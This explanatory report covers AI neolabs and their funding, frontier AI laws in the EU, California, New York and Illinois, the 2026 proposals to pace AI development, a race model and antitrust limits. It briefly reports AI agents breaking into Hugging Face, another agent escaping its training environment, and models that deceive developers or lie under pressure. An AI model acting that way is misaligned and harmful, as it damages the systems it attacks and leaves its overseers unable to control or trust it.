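| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | About $1 billion | Models that understand the physical world | No |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | About $1 billion | AI that learns from its own experience | No |
| Humans& | Eric Zelikman | $480 million | AI that works well with people | Planned |
| Periodic Labs | Liam Fedus, Ekin Dogus Cubuk | $300 million | AI scientists with robotic laboratories | No |

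### Copying the leaders, or trying something else

Reflection and Thinking Machines train models in roughly the same way as the leading developers, with pre-training followed by reinforcement learning. Reflection wants to compete with Chinese open-weight developers such as DeepSeek, according to Philenews. In October 2026 it was preparing a powerful open model with Nvidia's support, according to 72News' *Бывшие сотрудники Илона Маска запустили стартап с порталом времени для ИИ* (2026). The training method works, so the risk is mostly commercial. Both companies need a great deal of compute, and both publish weights that other companies can host more cheaply, as they did with Z.ai's models.

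Several other laboratories think the leaders' method is wrong or wasteful. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a system cannot learn how the physical world works just by predicting text. His laboratory, AMI Labs, works on models that predict how a situation will develop. Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, wants AI to learn by trial and error instead of from human writing. Epochal, founded by three former xAI employees, plans to show its model the internet as it stood on each past day, one day at a time. The model would have to predict what comes next without having read how events turned out.

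In Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs*, the fund's partners argue that the large developers are unlikely to pursue diffusion language models because they are making too much progress with ordinary ones to switch. An ordinary language model writes one token after another, while a diffusion model starts with a whole passage of noise or blanks and refines all of it over several rounds, which can be faster. The partners' argument gives a small company a good reason to try diffusion, but it overstates how narrowly the large developers focus on ordinary models, since Google showed an experimental diffusion version of Gemini in May 2025.

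Some laboratories have chosen a narrower field. Physical Intelligence has raised $1 billion to train models for robots, and collects its data from people who steer robots remotely through kitchens and bedrooms. World Labs, which the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li founded, has raised more than $1 billion for models that understand three-dimensional space. Project Prometheus and Periodic Labs have also specialized. Any of these companies could become a very successful business without training a general-purpose model.

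Discovery Loop is harder to classify. Dean, who was Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three other prominent Google engineers, and the company announced its funding in December. Its AI agents propose a hypothesis, run an experiment and use the result to plan the next one. They will start with machine learning and move on to fields such as medicine and materials. Dean says the agents have completed more than 5,000 rounds of improvements to the company's models and systems. If such rounds made each model better at producing the next, the company's 43 employees could catch up very quickly. Nobody has shown that this works without people. OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to automate their research, with far more chips.

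### How many could join the frontier

None of the new laboratories is a frontier developer yet, even by the looser test of scoring within ten points of the record on Epoch's index. In August 2026, Thinking Machines was a little over 12 points behind the record, a gap equal to more than ten months of progress at the leaders' recent pace.

Thinking Machines and Reflection could reach the frontier with known methods. If the November round closes, Thinking Machines will have raised at least $7 billion. That is not far below the $8.7 billion of capital spending that took xAI close to the frontier in 2025, but getting that close costs much more now. SSI, Discovery Loop, Flapping Airplanes and Ineffable Intelligence need a research breakthrough first. The next two years will therefore probably produce between zero and two new frontier developers, with a small chance that one of the others unexpectedly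 reaches the frontier. Most of the 29 or 40 laboratories will not become frontier developers.

A breakthrough might not help its inventor for long, either. NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West*, an investor's case for neolabs, argues that the leading developers can't rely on a new design to regain their advantage, because competitors have replicated every architectural advance of the past three years. But the same history suggests that the leading developers would copy a neolab's invention too.

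### What investors get if none of them does

Many investors are doubtful about neolabs. Low quotes one who expects the vast majority of them to make something only slightly better than what already exists, and who says that "if you’re incrementally better than alternatives, you don’t matter".

The investment can still make sense when success is unlikely. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion, 350 times as much as a start-up valued at $5 billion. If later funding rounds halve an early investor's share, a 1 in 175 chance that the start-up becomes as valuable as Anthropic is enough to break even, ignoring the years of waiting. Someone who invests in Thinking Machines at a valuation of $45 billion, including the new money, needs a much higher chance, about 1 in 20, and the company has just lost a third of its team.

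Venture investors also have some protection if a laboratory fails to reach its goal. They usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back from a sale before the founders and employees receive anything. Suppose investors pay $1 billion for a fifth of a laboratory, and a larger company later buys it for $1.5 billion. A fifth of the price would be $300 million, but the investors can take their $1 billion first. The founders and employees share the remaining $500 million, and many will get jobs with the buyer. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI showed in 2024 that a laboratory can pay investors back even without a formal sale.

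Specialised laboratories can find buyers too. In May 2026 the German software company SAP acquired Prior Labs, which trains models on tables of data, and committed more than €1 billion to the effort, according to NEA. General language models do not handle such data well enough for SAP's purposes.

This protection depends on the team staying together, because a buyer is mostly paying for people. If researchers accept offers from Meta or OpenAI one at a time, the larger company gets them without paying the start-up's investors anything. That helps explain why the departures from Thinking Machines rattled investors in January, even though the company still had plenty of money.

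Nvidia has less to lose than the venture funds, because other neolabs, like SSI, will probably spend much of their money on its chips.

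## Frontier AI laws and the companies their thresholds cover

If one of these laboratories trained a frontier model, its legal duties would depend mainly on the compute it had used and its revenue the year before. The European Union's AI Act uses compute to identify the riskiest general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois use it to identify frontier developers, and impose most duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

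### The four laws

The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of the model's capabilities.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The entries for the three states below come from the texts of the laws, published by AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).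 The start dates for the California and Illinois laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the fuller duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
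| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In the EU, the developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer must also meet the duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely, such as respecting copyright and summarising the training data.

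The three states require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover both the internal use and the release of the company's models. The company must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

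Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audits the most significant difference between the state laws. Illinois gives auditors access to unredacted documents and forbids a financial interest between auditor and developer. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the model is safe.

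### Which companies the laws cover

OpenAI and Anthropic must register in New York by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers. Google, Meta and SpaceX easily pass the revenue test. SpaceX also passes the compute test, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 3 was the first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Google and Meta very probably pass it too, but they do not publish their compute figures.

Epoch speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so one of the best models of 2025 may not count as a frontier model in any of the three states. OpenAI probably still qualifies as a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation and Epoch's cluster sizes and training times, that model's training run took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that "has trained" a frontier model, so a single large run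 seems to be enough.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". That seems too broad. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the state threshold and 3 per cent below the EU's. Later training could easily have taken the model past the EU threshold, but not close to the state one.

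The revenue test also lags, because it is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. Anthropic's revenue was about $390 million in 2024, so if SB 53 had applied in 2025, the company would have been exempt from the fuller duties all year, although it was already one of the three leading developers.

The states count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and X, so xAI would have met the revenue threshold before Grok earned much. A start-up with rich investors would not, as long as none of them controlled it.

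### A laboratory with $8 billion and no revenue

A laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $8 billion, earns nothing and has released no model, could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed and rental price assumed for Grok 4, the training would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, less than 2 per cent of the laboratory's money. With 285,000 H100-equivalents, it would take about ten days.

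If the total is exactly 10²⁶, none of the three state laws applies, because each requires a quantity "greater than" that. Suppose the run goes slightly over.

| Stage | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Possibly notify the Commission | Report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers, avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Report incidents and avoid misleading claims, if any of the work happens in New York | As in California, but perhaps only once the run passes 10²⁶ FLOP |
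| Internal use | Probably nothing more | The same | The same, if the model operates in New York | The same |
| Release | All the systemic-risk duties | Also a basic transparency report | Also a basic transparency report | Also a basic transparency report |

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main pre-training run, which supports early notification if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe. A developer with no such plan probably does not have to notify the Commission. The Act's preamble suggests that purely internal use does not count as putting a model on the market, unless that use is essential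 to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

California's law is also ambiguous about models still in training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with that much compute. If a half-trained model deceives its developers, the company may not yet have a frontier model to report on. The whistleblower rules avoid this problem because they cover any foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. Illinois's definition of a frontier developer omits intention, so a company may not count as one there until its run has crossed the threshold.

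SB 53 requires a laboratory to report a critical safety incident even if it happens during internal use, but it defines such incidents narrowly. The definition covers a catastrophe; a theft of the model or a loss of control that kills or injures someone; and deception by the model that materially raises catastrophic risk outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it involved that kind of deception.

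The basic transparency report lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. It does not have to mention any dangers the model poses. Giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so the developer could let testers use it without publishing the report.

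The laboratory would also not face the main fines for ignoring these duties, because all three states limit those to large frontier developers. An employee in California who suffered retaliation could still sue. If the laboratory released a model in Europe, however, it could be fined up to €15 million, because the maximum is the higher of that sum and 3 per cent of turnover, and the laboratory has no turnover.

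The New York law that Hochul signed in December 2025 would have covered the example laboratory. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, and the laboratory's $139 million exceeds that threshold. The March amendments replaced this spending test with the revenue test.

### Why a fixed threshold covers more every year

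In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected the cumulative number of notable models above the American threshold. Notable models are, roughly, those that are state of the art, widely used or historically important.

| Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
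| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median case, more than 100 models pass 10²⁷ FLOP by 2030, and the first passes 10²⁸ in 2028. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 paper by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

The counts grow because the largest training runs keep getting larger while the thresholds stay fixed. Epoch expects the largest run to use 4.6 times as much compute each year. In July 2025 a run of 10²⁶ FLOP was a fifth the size of Grok 4's. Two years later, on that trend, it would be about 1 per cent of the largest run, and many companies can afford 1 per cent of what the leader spends. Epoch also assumes that chips do about 1.3 times as much work per dollar each year, which would cut the example laboratory's bill from $139 million to about $37 million in five years. Rental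 prices rose in early 2026, so the bill will not fall steadily.

These projections count models, and one developer may train several, so the number of companies will rise more slowly. But Epoch counts only models with a new training run, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one. The state laws require a new report for every substantially modified model, so regulators may receive more reports than the projected number of models.

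Lawmakers could raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute keeps falling by a factor of 2.8 a year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. A rising threshold would keep the number of regulated models small, but it would stop covering models of that capability.

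The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature has to pass them.

### Few companies, few regulators

These laws are easier to enforce when they cover few companies. New York's new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. If five large developers register, the office will receive about 20 summaries of internal risk a year, few enough for a small team to read carefully. If 30 register, it will receive about 120. A new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office by reviewing the companies' frameworks.

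A small team can also get to know each company well enough to notice when it changes its framework or leaves something out. Illinois's auditors will need to know the companies just as well, but few people outside the leading developers have the expertise.

This approach depends on the dangerous models belonging to the companies the laws cover. The revenue test keeps the number of companies small by excluding developers with low sales, but a model's danger does not depend on its sales. California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation might then be needed.

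### Whether the rules protect incumbents

One objection to regulating frontier developers is that compliance adds a fixed cost, which is hardest for small companies to bear. There are few estimates of that cost. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several language models how much work an early version of the RAISE Act would create. Their estimates ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee. These figures are chatbots' guesses, and the bill later changed. Audits and dangerous-capability tests could also cost much more.

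Suppose compliance actually costs $10 million a year. The burden would fall more heavily on smaller companies, taking 2 per cent of revenue at a developer with $500 million a year but about 0.015 per cent at Anthropic, based on its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. But the need for chips and researchers is a far greater barrier to entry than compliance. xAI's owners had put $8.7 billion into capital spending by the time it approached the frontier, and $10 million is about a thousandth of that.

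New laboratories in the three states also avoid most of the paperwork until the year after they pass $500 million in revenue, so the laws, if anything, favour entrants. The objection is stronger in Europe, where a laboratory with no revenue has the same systemic-risk duties as Google, though it can stay out of the European market until it can afford to comply.

Established companies have a less obvious advantage under SB 53. According to its preamble, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The law largely made their existing practice mandatory, so they had little to change, while a newcomer whose revenue passes $500 million has to build the whole framework from scratch.

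### Who shaped the rules

The other objection is that a few large companies can influence the rules that govern them. The California Legislature lists only advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed the EU's voluntary code of practice as complying with California's rules. The final law lets companies substitute only federal rules, and only for incident reporting. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill. It passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

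New York is the best evidence for the objection. The RAISE Act originally required developers to test whether a model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before releasing it, and it covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs. The amendments removed both provisions and lowered the fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's explanation that the original text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Alex Bores, one of the law's sponsors, claimed in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that the bill had survived "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill".

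Outsiders can't separate the effect of lobbying from Hochul's own objections, but the companies certainly spent money on the wider dispute over AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were leading backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI rules it considers too restrictive. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

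So the developers did not act together, and the fund's backers wanted weaker rules rather than strict ones that only incumbents could meet. The rules have become stricter in some ways as well as weaker in others. Illinois added audits less than a year after California passed its law without them, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classes the Illinois bill as broadly bipartisan.

The developers' greatest influence comes from the laws themselves, which have each company write its own framework. A company pays a fine for breaking its framework, so it has a reason to promise little. xAI could follow its framework fully and still release a model that lies under pressure nearly half the time. Each company must also explain in its framework how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the handful of companies that lead the industry largely decide what that consensus is.

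The federal government may override state AI laws. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that Congress failed to impose a moratorium on them before SB 53 passed. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. His administration has since preferred a voluntary accord with the largest companies.

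The states could extend the fuller duties to laboratories without revenue, since one with $8 billion can afford a safety framework. They could do this by restoring New York's first test alongside the current one, so that either $500 million in revenue or $100 million in spending on frontier training would trigger those duties. The spending threshold would need regular adjustment because, on Epoch's assumptions, the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run could fall below $100 million within two years. A secretive developer's spending is also harder to check than its sales.

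## The 2026 proposals to slow down together

None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop more capable models. In 2026, leading developers and their employees began asking for such limits. They call this pacing: slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, usually by agreement among companies or states.

### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

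SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the signatories included staff of newer laboratories such as Thinking Machines. A few days later there were 1,324 signatories, and Willison (2026) lists Ilya Sutskever among them. They signed as individuals, so Sutskever's signature does not commit Safe Superintelligence (SSI) to anything.

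Amodei, who had also signed, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and that safety work could not keep up. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
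2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same that day, while Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Miller's (2026) *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a version of the plan. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product.

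The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were hostile. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chinese state media noted that Amodei also wanted to widen America's lead over China, and called the plan a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* summarises its terms. Under the accord, each company should have internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Nobody can enforce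 the accord in court, and none of the four safeguards limits the pace of development.

The document has only 308 words and sets no deadlines or penalties, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, which argues that the signatories already did everything in it. If Congress later makes the document law, the signatories will have written rules they already meet. The leaders of Microsoft, Amazon and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. None of the new laboratories or Chinese developers signed. Nvidia did, although it has invested in both SSI and Thinking Machines.

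### The November proposals

An agreement to limit progress needs a way to measure it. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

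On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

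Perplexity is convenient because developers already track it, and OpenAI has published its own scores. But scores are comparable only if every company uses the same text and counts tokens the same way. A developer that has seen the text can also train on it. Perplexity mostly measures pre-training, too. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss much of what worries people. OpenAI says it would also use other tests.

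Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day, outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the government could block a model it judged unsafe, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

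The wait is meant to stop a runaway process. Suppose a model takes 120 days to build its successor, and each later model works twice as fast as the one before. The steps take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and so on, and their total never reaches 240 days, however many models follow. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days puts a minimum on every step, so no more than four to six models a year could each help to build the next. The developer could still use older models during the wait, so research would continue, but without the newest model's extra speed.

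Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days for itself, with an exception for safety research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this barely worth commenting on. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as he imagines, a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days in total, whereas the wait that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own standard the legal wait might be long enough, but Anthropic's is too short.

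Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Since mid-October it has given six METR researchers access similar to an employee's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz welcomes this in his thezvi blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

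Amodei still thinks a complete pause is infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders disagree and have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

### A model of the race

In their 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to show why the number of developers might matter. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level determines everyone's risk of disaster.

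A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everybody knows that the leader has a skill of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.6, and that e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing just under 0.3, which is worth about 0.3 to it. Losing would be worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the runner-up cuts its safety and wins. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up would have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth slightly less than 0.2. Losing would be worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to try.

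More generally, if the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, winning is worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up and losing is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up leaves the leader alone as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

Now suppose there are n teams, and each one's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that the best team is ahead by more than x is (1 − x)ⁿ. Averaging the leader's safety over all possible leads gives

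expected safety = (1 − (1 − e)ⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (e(n + 1))

| Number of teams | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

With more teams, the best two are usually closer together, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. Enmity between teams matters about as much as the number of teams. With five teams, halving enmity from e = 0.5 raises expected safety from 0.33 to 0.55, almost as much as removing three teams would. A windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to share enormous profits, is one way to make losing less painful.

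A new laboratory makes this race more dangerous only if it gets close to the leader. When every laboratory's skill is known, one that stays in fifth place does not affect the danger.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's abilities. A runner-up that knows the leader's position can work out how much safety it must give up to win. On this logic, OpenAI could make the race more dangerous by publishing its perplexity scores, unless the scores lead to an agreement. But companies can hardly agree on limits without some way of seeing how far the others have got.

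### Where the model fits badly

So far the race has had no finishing line, and a company can lose the lead without losing everything. Records on Epoch's index have typically lasted about seven weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each earn billions of dollars a quarter, whichever of them is ahead. This would change if the first developer to automate its research pulled permanently ahead of the rest, as Amodei worries it might, so the model may fit the next few years better than it fits the last few.

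The teams also race only once, whereas real developers meet again with every release and can punish a company that breaks its word. In the textbook theory of cartels, n equal companies share a profit in each period. One that cheats takes the whole profit once and gets nothing afterwards. Cooperation lasts only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ is how much a company values the next period compared with this one. Two companies need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and eight need 0.875. So fewer companies are also better at keeping an agreement, at least in theory. But if each thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the current round will settle the race for good, δ cannot be higher than 0.67, and five companies will not cooperate.

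*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which safe teams spend more and move more slowly. When the prize is near, teams that ignore safety do best. In this model, regulation helps only under certain conditions, because the faster, riskier path is sometimes better for society too.

Fear of a disaster may not hold developers back either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which companies race however terrible the disaster would be. If a rival is about to release an equally risky system, a company faces the same danger whether it releases its own or waits, so the danger does not affect its decision. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a competitor's own interest. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which raises the risk for everyone, and that the rewards of winning may be smaller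 than they look. The second paper is right that a rival's speed is not fixed, but its advice against racing is hard to follow for a company that cannot tell whether its rivals will slow down too.

Finally, Armstrong and his co-authors left out regulators. If a government could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.8 on every team, expected safety would be at least 0.8 whether there were two teams or eight. The number of developers would then matter mainly because two companies are easier to check than eight.

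### Rivalry and restraint in 2026

The companies have behaved partly as the model predicts. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the rule s = Δ/e, in which a developer adopts only as much safety as its lead allows. The July letter's signatories also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

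The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. A long pause by Anthropic alone would be expensive. Its prospectus shows compute commitments and leases costing about $8 billion every six weeks in the year from October 2026. Anthropic has to pay for the computers even while it waits to train a new model, though it can use them for customers or safety research.

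Developers have also stopped work to their own disadvantage. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Altman said on a podcast that the world "may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, after another agent escaped from its training environment, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI says this pause had "a real competitive cost".

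A company that has just lost control of its agents has good reasons to stop besides restraint, including lawsuits and regulators. Anthropic's postponement is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, and Anthropic was two points behind OpenAI in September. The delay could therefore plausibly keep Anthropic from taking a turn in the lead.

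Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though they had been volatile since the listing.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all backed pacing in September, but the slowdown has been hard to see from outside. Anthropic released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, and OpenAI also kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

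### When an agreement to slow down is unlawful

A company can delay its own model without breaking competition law, but agreeing with rivals to delay together can break it. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement to fix prices or cut output as illegal whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it, a test called the rule of reason.

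Safety is a weaker defence of an agreement to limit competition than it sounds. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that companies may not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments belong in Congress. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would seem to be making a similar argument.

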